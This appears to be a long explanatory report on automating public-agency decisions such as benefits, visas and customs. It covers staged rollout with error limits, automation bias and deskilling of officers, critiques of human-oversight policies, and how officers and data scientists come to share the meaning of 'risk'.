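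Recidiviz grades errors by the harm they could do. A note that wrongly records that someone uses drugs counts as "bad", because it could lead to the wrong official response. An action item assigned to the wrong person makes the note "partial". The tool moves to the next phase only if both kinds of error are rare enough, and the limits get stricter each time. A sustained rise in errors sends the tool back a phase. Human reviewers keep checking samples after full release, partly because the underlying AI models can change unpredictably.

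This tool drafts records and does not decide cases, and Inagaki does not publish the error limits. The early phases are also too small to reveal rare errors quickly. If the tool makes a dangerous error once in 500 meetings, a phase with 20 meetings a week will produce one about every 25 weeks. At the limit of phase 3, people check 20 outputs a week, down from 50 in phase 2, and flagged outputs count toward the 20. A cautious start will reveal common faults quickly, but an agency needs large samples later to find rare ones.

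A benefits agency could follow a similar plan. After a silent trial, the software would approve one simple group of claims, and officers would re-decide every claim before the letters went out. If errors stayed below a preset limit, officers would then re-decide only a random sample, and the agency could add another group.

The agency should also decide beforehand which results would lead it to reverse a step. Suppose officers check 100 automatic approvals a week and the agency tolerates an error rate of 0.5 per cent. Even if the software meets that standard, officers would find two or more errors in about one week in eleven, so reversing at two would cause several false alarms a year. They would find three or more by chance about once in 70 weeks. If the true rate rose to 2 per cent, they would find three or more in about one week in three, so the agency would usually notice within a month.

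The agency should act on some signs without waiting for such a count. One serious error that a rule could easily repeat is enough to suspend that rule. If the law changes, the agency should return the affected cases to officers the same day. It should investigate an unexplained fall in exceptions as well as an unexplained rise, because the software may be approving something new. If officers become too busy to complete the quality sample, the agency should automate fewer cases, since it no longer knows how many errors it is making.

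Reversing a step requires staff, however. In the earlier example, officers would have to take back 25,000 cases a year, or about 480 a week. An agency that has already cut the posts may be unable to take back the cases, whatever its quality sample shows.

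## What happens to officers' attention and skill when only hard cases reach them?

An agency can take cases back from its software only if its officers still know how to decide them. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over when it fails. The ironies are the ways automating the easy work makes the remaining human work harder.

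### Bainbridge's ironies in a benefits office

Bainbridge describes a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls an arbitrary collection. In a benefits office, this might mean unreadable payslips, claimants with two addresses, suspected forgeries and couples who say they are only flatmates. These files have little in common except that the software didn't settle them, and an officer may see some kinds only a few times a year.

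Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge warns that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may now be inexperienced. But operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. People also recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it by using it and finding out whether it worked. An officer who hasn't decided an ordinary claim for three years will be slow and unsure when a change in the law sends thousands of them back to officers, which is also when the office will be busiest.

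The comparison is limited because a plant operator may have almost nothing to do between failures, while an officer who handles exceptions works all day. Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience. Officers may therefore get better at difficult claims, but they lose practice with ordinary ones, and with it their sense of what is normal.

Bainbridge also observed that operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Officers learn this kind of background from ordinary files, such as which employer has just cut everyone's hours or which bank has redesigned its statements. Without those files, an officer who receives one odd-looking statement has to find out whether the bank changed its format or the claimant forged the statement.

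Watching for rare failures is harder still. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An officer who must tick a box to confirm each of 300 automatic approvals a day is in a similar position.

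The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that the designer installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. The operator cannot repeat the calculation at the machine's speed, so can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Checking is less hopeless in an office, where an officer can telephone an employer or think about a file overnight. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't short of time. But an officer who has two minutes and only the facts the software used is in much the same position as her operator.

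Officers' loss of skill may take years to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, an agency's first years of automation may go well because its officers learned the work before it was automated.

### Do officers believe the machine too readily?

Many officers receive advice from software instead of watching it work, and the usual fear is automation bias, in which people defer to a machine more than they would to a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers using a prediction of performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.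 Participants who were told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often in the first experiment, which had 605 participants, or in the second, which had 904.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was similar whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

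The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants even before the scandal.

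These results are also less reassuring than they seem, because the test compares responses to a machine's advice with responses to a human expert's. Someone who accepts bad advice as readily from the expert as from the machine shows no automation bias in this test, but still isn't checking enough.

Police officers seem to trust advice more when it agrees with them. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offender's escape routes, and officers chose where to help fence off the area. They trusted and followed recommendations more when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. This tendency protects the public when the officer is right and the software is wrong, but it also means good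 software will correct few of an officer's mistakes.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, found that the same caseworkers sometimes relied too much on suggestions labelled as a chatbot's and sometimes too little. They asked 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions each about food benefits. These caseworkers advise applicants but cannot decide claims. Those working alone answered 49 per cent correctly. The others saw the suggestions, which the researchers had written in advance so that between 53 and 100 per cent were correct.

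The best suggestions raised accuracy by 27 percentage points and the worst by 8. But on the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so caseworkers were following bad advice on questions they would probably have got right alone. They also rejected much good advice, since accuracy on the hardest questions rose only from 22 to 65 per cent when every suggestion was correct. Officers who receive only exceptions work on hard questions all day, so ignoring good advice may be as big a problem for them as following bad advice.

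Professionals don't reliably notice discriminatory advice. In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether the AI was designed to be fair or was discriminatory.

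In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of workers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. They rarely changed a decision to match a score. An agency that sends its officers only uncertain cases will mostly show them the mid-range scores that these workers disregarded.

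### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws assume that an officer will catch the software's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world that call for a person to judge an algorithm's output in individual cases. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

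Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. Policies let officers override the algorithm, but most evidence suggests that people override it in the wrong cases. Some policies expect officers to understand the algorithm, but explanations can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify, which undermines policies that tell officers to weigh all the evidence. Observers in London found that police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

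Green's second complaint is that oversight makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame for its errors. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The officers should have investigated properly, but Green is right that the leaders made the more important mistake.

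Sending officers only the exceptions can also shift blame onto them. An officer's name is attached to every difficult decision but to none of the automatic approvals. When a newspaper reports a bad refusal, the agency can name the officer who had 15 minutes to decide it, while the people who set the threshold remain anonymous.

The main reply to Green is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that overseers need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. In an agency, that means authority to depart from the score without penalty, facts beyond those the software used, and enough time to consider them. The hotline screeners in Pennsylvania who resisted miscalculated scores had at least the extra facts. In the child-protection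 trial *Better Together?*, simulations suggested that workers and the algorithm together would be more efficient and equitable than the algorithm alone.

The evidence for automation bias also depends heavily on who takes part in the studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that did not find it tested experts on tasks like their own, and the few that did find it under those conditions reported much weaker effects. Thirteen studies are not many, but the pattern is a good reason to doubt that results from online workers apply fully to officers.

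Green and defenders of oversight disagree less than they seem to, because Green doesn't want to remove people. He wants agencies to test whether officers can oversee a particular tool before adopting it, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with practitioners. Agencies would then publish the results for democratic approval. Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

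When a decision needs discretion or the algorithm is doubtful, and nobody has tested how well people decide with the algorithm's help, Green would by default leave the decision to people alone. This is sensible for a tool that flags people for investigation. But officers working alone have often not been tested either, and in Dakar they valued property worse than a simple formula did. An agency should test officers both with and without the algorithm before assuming that it is safer for them to work alone.

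The EU's AI Act requires much less than a test. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 14 obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Making overseers aware is easy, but if Green is right about training, it will not be enough.

### Harder files and old targets

Suppose an officer decides 20 claims a day, 12 routine ones that take 10 minutes each and eight hard ones that take 35, for a total of 400 minutes. Once software takes the routine claims, the officer has time for about 11 hard ones. If the manager keeps the old target of 20, the officer has 20 minutes for each hard claim instead of 35.

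The officer will also appear to be getting worse. An officer who makes mistakes in 2 per cent of routine claims and 10 per cent of hard ones used to have an overall error rate of about 5 per cent. When only hard claims reach that officer, the rate rises to 10 per cent, even though the officer decides each kind of claim as well as before. An agency should set new targets whenever it changes the threshold, using timings and error rates from the files that now reach officers.

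*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure may both increase overreliance on software, and an officer who gets only hard files but still has the old target faces both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. If accepting the software's recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, a busy officer will probably accept more bad recommendations. The agency could require a short reason for either choice.

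Heavy caseloads can make decisions worse even when no software is involved. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe American benefit decisions as a "roulette" in which the outcome may depend more on who decides a claim than on its facts. They blame caseload pressure for making decisions less accurate and consistent.

Even officers with time to spare may not spend it on the hard cases. The employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg showed officers an algorithm's forecast of how long newly registered people would stay unemployed, and wanted them to give more help to those at risk of a long spell. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) covers 86 officers and 3,183 job seekers from October 2013 to February 2014. Each officer saw the forecast for a random half of their cases.

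Officers did the opposite of what the service wanted. When someone was forecast to be unemployed only briefly, officers were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, and those people left unemployment sooner. Arni and Körtner attribute this to fear of blame. A supervisor who can see that a case should have been easy may blame the officer for a slow result, but would see the same result in a hard case as bad luck. They did not measure this fear directly, but the explanation fits, because officers favoured the cases they themselves considered easy only when they saw the forecast. An agency that labels files by difficulty should therefore check whether its supervisors reward officers for work on the difficult ones.

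### Officers who have never seen a normal file

A new officer who has seen only exceptions can't compare a doubtful file with thousands of ordinary ones, as an officer who learned the job before automation can. Suppose half the doubtful visa applications contain a large recent bank deposit, and so do half the automatically approved ones. The new officer, who sees only the doubtful ones, may come to treat the deposit as a warning sign. Taylor's manager avoided this mistake because he still received a summary of the whole business.

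The new officer's mistake can then spread to the software, because any refusals based on recent deposits become training labels for the next model. The quality sample also becomes less reliable, because it depends on officers recognising a wrong approval among ordinary files.

Changes in staffing can also cut new officers off from experienced ones. According to the Roosevelt Institute, Indiana modernised applications for food and medical benefits by ending interviews with career caseworkers. Applicants instead entered their own information and spoke to newly hired call-centre employees, who lacked the caseworkers' experience.

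Bainbridge recommends practice on a simulator, which can be very primitive if it only has to teach how a plant normally behaves. An agency already has the material for similar practice in its closed files. A trainee could decide 200 of them in their natural mix of easy and hard cases, compare the answers with those of senior officers, and then move on to exceptions. Closed files cannot prepare anyone for a kind of fraud nobody has seen yet. For unknown faults, Bainbridge advises teaching general strategies. She notes the irony of training people to follow instructions and then relying on them to provide intelligence.

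### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Explanations have a poor record as a remedy. They made no difference to the Dutch police officers. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and screen design second, and these results support that order.

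Asking officers to decide before they see the machine's answer has better experimental support. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that this reduced overreliance, but people preferred and trusted designs that didn't require it. Deciding first also takes time. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

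Deciding before seeing the score could also make officers stick to their own answers, which would worsen the underreliance that Gosciak and colleagues found. It also doesn't control what officers do next. Officers in Fribourg recorded their own forecasts before seeing the algorithm's and still directed their efforts to the wrong people. The method suits decisions where following a bad score would do serious harm, such as stopping a benefit. For other decisions, an agency could have officers decide first on a random share of files and compare the results. Canada's immigration department avoids the problem by withholding the system's analysis from officers altogether, but then they cannot benefit from it.

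Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and officers could similarly have routine files mixed into their work. She based her suggestion on what psychologists know about memory and practice, not on a trial in a benefits office. Two routine claims a day, at 10 minutes each, would take only 5 per cent of the officer's time in the example above. If the agency picks these claims at random from the automatic approvals and hides the software's answer, they also serve as its quality sample. New officers should get more of them.

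Planted test cases measure attention directly. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a visa office could insert a file with a forged payslip. An officer given two planted files a week would see about 100 in a year. If the officer caught 80, the true detection rate could be from about 71 to 87 per cent, so the agency should use the results to judge the whole office and be cautious about ranking individuals.

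Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An agency can reduce this danger by telling officers that it plants test files containing errors, revealing each one soon after the decision, and making clear that the error was deliberate. This would also give officers feedback, which they rarely get from real cases. The agency should not use real applicants' files for these tests, since an error that an officer missed could lead to a real decision.

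Rotation would let officers move between exceptions, quality samples and appeals, so that each sees the whole range of cases. It can also disrupt work if the agency ignores who is good at what. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report an experiment with Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomly gave analysts lists of cases chosen either by managers or by an algorithm. Using the algorithm instead of managers reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points, because managers had used their discretion to match cases with analysts. The trial measured punctuality, not skill, so it isn't evidence against rotation itself. It does suggest letting a manager who knows the officers set the rotation timetable, and accepting some delay while officers relearn the ordinary work.

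## How do officers and data scientists come to share a language of risk?

Officers, data scientists and managers can discuss "risk" for a whole meeting without noticing that they mean different things by it. An officer usually means that something in a particular file looks suspicious, such as a bank statement printed in two fonts. A data scientist means the probability of the label the model predicts. A manager means expected loss, which is the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by the size of the loss.

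Suppose 1,000 people in one group apply for visas. Officers refuse 200 of them, 40 for documents they confirm to be false and 160 for ordinary reasons, such as too little money for the trip. Two models may both be perfectly calibrated and still produce different risk scores for this group, 20 per cent if the model learns from refusals and 4 per cent if it learns from confirmed false documents.

Confusing the two figures can waste money. At the invented prices used earlier, a review costs 30 and a wrong approval costs 600. For an agency that wants to catch forgeries, a 4 per cent risk means an expected loss of 24 per applicant, which is less than the cost of a review, so it isn't worth having an officer check everyone's documents. If someone gives the manager the 20 per cent figure instead, the expected loss seems to be 120, and the agency will check them all.

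Customs officials also give "risk" other meanings. In *If algorithms dream of Customs, do customs officials dream of algorithms?*, Mikuriya and Cantens imagine two algorithms, one of which detects more fraud but mostly misses illegal weapons. They would probably choose the other, because its mistakes are more numerous but less serious. They also report that in countries with severe penalties for losing public revenue, officials hesitate to rely on risk analysis because they fear punishment if it misses a fraud. For those officials, risk includes the chance of being punished, so they may want to open a container even if the chance of fraud is 1 per cent.

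### What the label records

The 4 per cent figure is a minimum, because it counts only the forgeries that officers found. For the same reason, Mikuriya and Cantens object to saying that a customs model predicts fraud. Police forces have better data in this respect, since victims report crimes that no officer witnessed.

Suppose the visa officers verified the documents of only the 250 most doubtful-looking applicants and found the 40 false ones. That is 16 per cent of the files, with an expected loss of 96 per file, so those checks were clearly worthwhile. Checking the other 750 would be worthwhile if more than 5 per cent of them contained false documents. Officers would have to verify a random sample of those files to find out.

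A refusal label has a different weakness, because it records what officers did. If one office refuses applicants at twice the rate of another with similar files, a model trained on those refusals will make the first office's applicants look twice as risky.

Canada's visitor-visa models learn from labels of this kind. IRCC, the immigration department, says such a tool can estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar file. Officer approval is a sensible label for choosing which approvals to automate, but it does not measure the chance that a visitor will overstay, which is what most people would take "risky" to mean.

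### Rules, disputed files and feedback codes

After choosing a label, officers and data scientists still have to exchange what they know. Suppose an experienced officer distrusts some employers' letters because they "feel wrong". A data scientist can't use that description, so the two look through a few letters together and notice that the suspicious ones give a mobile number but no office number. The agency can now write an officer rule that sends such letters for review, and test it on closed files whose letters officers had verified. If 6 per cent of the matching letters were false, compared with 1 per cent of the others, the hunch had some predictive value, but the officer also learns that 94 per cent of such letters were genuine.

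At IRCC, four kinds of specialist review each rule, whether officers or software produced it. The rule is an if-then statement that all of them can read. According to IRCC, lawyers consider the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the legislation, and policy experts check the rule against the government's guidance on automated decisions. Migration officers assess its relevance to the programme's requirements, and data analysts check that it groups applications consistently.

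Disputed files show officers and data scientists what kind of disagreement they have. If an officer refused someone whom the model rated almost certain to be approved, the officer may have seen a fact that the system has no field for, or may have misread the law. Officers and data scientists may also disagree about how much doubt justifies a refusal, which a senior official has to settle because more data won't. Each person should write down a reason before they meet to discuss the file, or the most confident one will tend to shape what the others remember.

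Feedback codes do a similar job on a larger scale. *Solutions for Optimizing Customs and Border Processing* (Squirrell, 2022) recommends that customs inspectors choose from a fixed list to record what they found, which declared items it concerned and what they did next. Squirrell works for TTEK, which sells customs software, but the advice is sound. A rule meant to catch goods declared under the wrong tariff code may instead catch goods that the importer described wrongly. If inspectors can record only "irregularity", the rule will seem to work as intended.

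Inspectors also need a code for recording that they found nothing. Without it, a data scientist who receives 50 cases of fraud cannot tell whether they came from 60 inspections, which would be an impressive result, or from 5,000, which would be a poor one.

Codes are reliable only if officers enter them accurately. Squirrell warns that officers sometimes keep working the old way while appearing to follow the new one, and suggests treating very short inspections as a sign that someone clicked through the form. It is reasonable to ask about these inspections, but some are short because the goods are easy to check.

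### What Canada calls its easy files

Agencies also have to name the groups that their software creates. IRCC has used several names for the applications that can skip an officer's eligibility check. The table compares its wording over seven years, including in its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* (2020) and its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. IRCC had published the strategy by February 2026, when CIC News' *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* (2026) reported on it.

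| Date | Document | Files the software may approve | Files for officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Slides by Laferrière and McPherson | "straightforward, low-risk"; "low complexity" | "complex"; medium or high complexity |
| January 2020 | IRCC, privacy summary | "routine and straightforward" | "more complex" |
| February 2022 | IRCC, parliamentary briefing | "routine" | "non-routine" |
| March 2022 | IRCC, the same briefing, revised | "non-complex" | "non-routine" |
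| September 2024 | IRCC, ministerial note | "routine"; "straightforward" | "more complex or sensitive" |
| By February 2026 | IRCC, AI strategy | "straightforward, low-risk" | sorted by "complexity" |

The department therefore moved from "low-risk" towards "routine" and "complexity", but the words already overlapped in 2019, and "low-risk" has come back. Meurrens Law also reports that in a 2021 pilot for spouses, applications that the model deemed "low risk/low complexity" went into a green bin. In its list of tools, IRCC uses neither term for triage, which it bases on "file properties", and refers to risk only for the tool that looks for fraud.

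The change from "risk" to "complexity" in the tier names may affect how an officer reads a file. In tests of the work-permit model, every South Korean applicant went to the middle tier because of a compulsory medical examination. "Medium complexity" describes those applicants fairly, while "medium risk" would suggest that something was wrong with them. The new name does not by itself move anyone to another tier, and the models still learn from the same labels, which are officers' approvals and refusals.

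"Complexity" can mislead too. An application from someone with no money, no job and a previous removal order may be very easy to refuse, but software that is only allowed to approve has to send it to an officer, who receives it as a complex case. The word can also implicitly include risk, as when the minister, in an explanation to Parliament recorded by openparliament.ca, gave a security flag as an example of a complexity.

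The changing names also make one of IRCC's best-known figures harder to interpret. Laferrière and McPherson compared "low risk" files from before the pilot with "Tier 1" files afterwards, and reported that officers handled the Tier 1 files 87 per cent faster. By February 2022 the figure was being described as applying to "routine" files, and by March to non-complex ones. But if Tier 1 contains easier files than the old low-risk group did, some of the time saved is due to the easier files.

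IRCC's strategy applies the word "risk" to AI as well as to applicants. It grades uses of AI as low, medium or high risk, and it counts identifying "low-risk files" as a medium-risk use. It also lists triaging applications among administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". Federal rules cover triage when a machine has defined the criteria, but an analyst who relied on the strategy's wording could wrongly conclude that such a tool needs no assessment.

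### Can people cooperate without agreeing?

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) is a well-known sociological account of how people with different aims work on the same thing. It is based on a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and made the zoologist Joseph Grinnell its first director. Grinnell wanted evidence about evolution and the environment, and depended on amateur collectors, university administrators and hired hands who had other interests.

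Star and Griesemer found that these people could cooperate without consensus. Grinnell gave collectors precise instructions for taking and describing specimens, so a collector could supply usable evidence without caring about the theory. The museum also relied on what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which different groups can use in their own ways but which keep enough in common for everyone to recognise them. They describe four types, including repositories, such as a collection of specimens, and standardised forms.

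An agency's archive of closed files is a repository that different groups use for different purposes. An officer looks there for a precedent, a data scientist for training data and a manager for the average handling time. These groups also share inspection forms and if-then rules but use them for their own purposes.

The comparison fails in an important respect, because a collector and a zoologist could value the same bird for different reasons and both be satisfied, but a visa applicant gets only one decision. If a number on the file affects that decision, the officer and the data scientist have to agree on which event it refers to, even if they still disagree about how much it matters.

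Galison's *Trading Zone* offers a related idea from the history of physics. Physicists and engineers who built radar and particle detectors worked in different traditions but exchanged results, much as two peoples can trade goods that they value differently. A trading zone is the setting in which such groups work out how to exchange boundary objects, the things they share. The physicists and engineers did this by developing a contact language, which might begin as a few jargon terms and grow into something like a pidgin. In an agency, "Tier 1", "false positive" and "hit" are words of such a pidgin.

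Galison also argues that science is strong and stable because it is disunified, and something similar is true of agencies. An officer who completely adopted the data scientist's outlook might stop noticing the two fonts on the bank statement, since the model has no field for fonts. Officers and data scientists should aim to understand each other's numbers and reasons while continuing to notice different things.

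### What fieldworkers have found

Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, studied how such cooperation works inside a large American internet company. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, in a team of eight to eleven. They describe disputes about whether numbers were clear-cut, whether to believe findings that matched or contradicted intuition, whether the data were credible and whether anyone needed to understand the model.

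Data scientists gained confidence partly by reproducing models and results, but this was not enough for a whole project because other specialists judged it by other standards. People negotiated between those standards until they had enough trust to act, though not absolute trust. This fits the idea of a trading zone quite well. But an agency, unlike a company, cannot settle for what its own staff find acceptable, because it also has to justify its decisions to the people it refuses.

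In the Belgian customs service, most of the exchange goes through forms. For *Customs at a Distance and Abstract Police*, Lenjou (2025) spent three months with the service, met more than 70 officers and interviewed 39 people inside and outside it. Officers used to choose, schedule and inspect goods themselves. Now a central department in Brussels writes risk profiles, regional teams refine the selections, a control room schedules the inspections and front-line officers carry them out. Control-room staff usually don't look at the profiles.

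Officials in Brussels wanted to know why goods did or did not comply, and complained that the feedback they received often lacked the context needed to judge a profile. Front-line officers complained that nobody explained why the goods had been selected. They also had limited time, which had to cover driving to the site and finding the goods, and they had to use one of three feedback systems depending on the type of declaration. Both complaints seem justified, and each problem makes the other worse, because an officer who doesn't know what the profile was meant to detect can hardly report whether it was there.

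A feedback form is a typical boundary object, and the Belgian case is a reason not to expect too much of one. Everyone recognised the form, but it did not give staff in Brussels the information they needed. Better codes would help. Squirrell proposes timing inspections from assignment to completion, but those times would depend partly on traffic in Belgium.

The people Lenjou interviewed said informal contact worked better. Risk experts and front-line officers sometimes met while preparing large operations, and came to understand each other's work and time pressures. The regional teams also brought some local knowledge into the selections. The study did not measure whether any of this helped officers find more fraud.

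Withholding some information from front-line officers helps guard against bribery. One officer told Lenjou that a drug gang can no longer achieve much by bribing a single inspector, because someone else selects the container. An agency could keep the selection secret until the inspection begins and then tell the officer the reason for it. This would preserve much of the protection, although an officer who sees enough reasons will eventually learn the profiles.

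Some organisations appoint translators instead. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva followed the Dutch police for 31 months as the force introduced software that predicted crime. Intelligence officers had to explain its predictions to police managers. At first they passed the predictions on, and later they interpreted them. Eventually they replaced the predictions with their own judgements, because nobody could explain how the model had reached its results.

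The translators' judgements may have been better than the model's. But a manager who acts on a translation shaped by those judgements may believe it comes from the data, and an evaluation of the software would then partly measure the translators' work. Agencies that use translators should record the original prediction alongside the translator's version, so they can later compare both with what happened.

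The Danish Business Authority, which registers companies and checks their accounts, put more of its effort into limiting its models. Aleksandre Asatiani and colleagues describe how it set clear boundaries for what each model did, chose the training data carefully and controlled the model's inputs and outputs. This can make a shared language easier to develop, because a caseworker doesn't have to understand a neural network to know that it only checks whether a document is signed. Limiting a model helps less with a broad question such as whether a visitor will go home.

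### Customs officials and data scientists in one project

The World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body, has organised this kind of exchange on purpose. Its BACUDA project, short for "Band of Customs Data Analysts", brings customs officials and data scientists together to develop methods that member countries can use. The work has included fraud detection, forecasts of customs revenue and the collection of online prices, according to Mikuriya and Cantens. (Mikuriya was the WCO's secretary general at the time.)

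Nigeria's customs service gave the BACUDA team five years of transaction-level import records. In March 2020, the service began using the resulting algorithms to detect undervalued goods in live data from Tin Can Island Port, near Lagos (WCO 2020). "Undervalued" is a better term than "risky" because officers and data scientists can both check a declared price against evidence.

The plan was to compare the results with those from Onne Port, where officers would use traditional methods. Comparing two ports gives weak evidence, since they may handle different goods and importers. Mikuriya and Cantens suggest a better design, in which randomly chosen periods of fully automated selection alternate with periods in which officers make all the selections.

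Kim and colleagues, who worked with the WCO, separated two meanings of risk in their DATE model, which predicts both the chance of fraud and the extra duty for each shipment. Suppose one shipment has a 40 per cent chance of fraud and $50 of duty at stake, and another has a 5 per cent chance and $2,000. An officer who wants to catch fraud would open the first, but a finance ministry would prefer the second because its expected duty is $100 rather than $20. Showing both figures to the officer and the ministry would at least let them see what they disagree about.

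Even with a shared language of risk, officers and data scientists would still disagree about the purpose of inspections. Mikuriya and Cantens observe that researchers typically call an algorithm good if it needs fewer inspections to find nearly as much fraud as officers do. That suits governments that want trade to flow, but customs officers want to find more fraud. Teaching officers statistics will not remove this conflict, because both sides already understand the figures.

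### When a shared word misleads

Once everyone uses the same word, they have less reason to ask what it means. Suppose 1 per cent of all applicants submit false documents, and the data scientists call a group "high-risk" because its rate is 8 per cent, eight times the average. An officer who hears "high-risk" may expect most of the group to have submitted false documents, although 92 out of 100 have not. The cut-off may also be poorly justified. Squirrell admits that the developers of customs models currently set such thresholds somewhat arbitrarily.

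According to Mikuriya and Cantens, some police software can report that a place is "at risk" without revealing the degree of risk or whether it picked the place at random. They value this because it leaves patrols room for initiative, and randomness does make patrols harder to predict. But telling an officer that a randomly chosen street is at risk is misleading, and could make an innocent person there look suspicious. The software could instead report that the place was "selected for a check", which would be true whether or not the choice was random.

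A shared form can also prevent people from raising an objection. According to doc.surf's *boundary object*, Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports, argues that creating a boundary object is always to some extent an exercise of power. That may not always be true, but it applies to feedback codes. If data scientists write the list and include no code such as "the reason for selection made no sense", officers can report problems with the goods but not with the model. Officers should therefore help write the codes and be able to add new ones.

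Deference is harder to detect, because it looks like agreement. Suppose software marks the visa group described at the beginning of this section as high-risk because officers refuse 20 per cent of it. Officers who see the mark look harder for reasons to refuse, and the next year they refuse 25 per cent. A model retrained on those refusals will estimate a higher risk, although officers still confirm false documents in only 4 per cent of cases. An agency that tracks both rates will notice the gap widening. The gap may have another cause, such as a new rule about savings, so the agency should have other officers decide a random sample of the group's files without seeing the mark.

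IRCC trains officers to understand that the lack of an automatic approval is not a recommendation to refuse, according to its September 2024 note. Green's review found that automation bias can persist after training, so the department should also test whether officers apply this in their decisions.

An agency can easily find hidden disagreement by giving officers and data scientists the same 20 closed files and the same label, such as "high-risk". Each person writes down what event the label refers to and how many of 100 similar applicants it would apply to. If the answers range from 5 to 80, the agency should stop using the label on files and write a plain statement instead, such as "officers confirmed false documents in 8 of every 100 similar applications last year".

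## Who exercises judgment once the rules are in software?

Even after officers and data scientists agree on what a rule means, the person who writes it into software has to settle questions that officers used to settle one file at a time. Suppose students who live at home receive a smaller grant. An officer could decide case by case whether a student who sleeps at her grandmother's during the week lives at home, but a programmer has to choose one answer for all such students or send them all to an officer.

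### From the counter to the code

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of officers' judgement in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Street-level bureaucrats are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens receive. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) quotes Lipsky's central claim that these employees' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

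Officers make policy in this way partly because they are always short of time. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens point out in *Automated Discretion* (2020) that a tax office has far too few people to check every return fully, so its officers must choose what to check. The rules also leave room for disagreement, for example about whether a breach of fire regulations is serious enough for someone to lose a permit. As a result, people can experience the same law quite differently depending on which officer they get.

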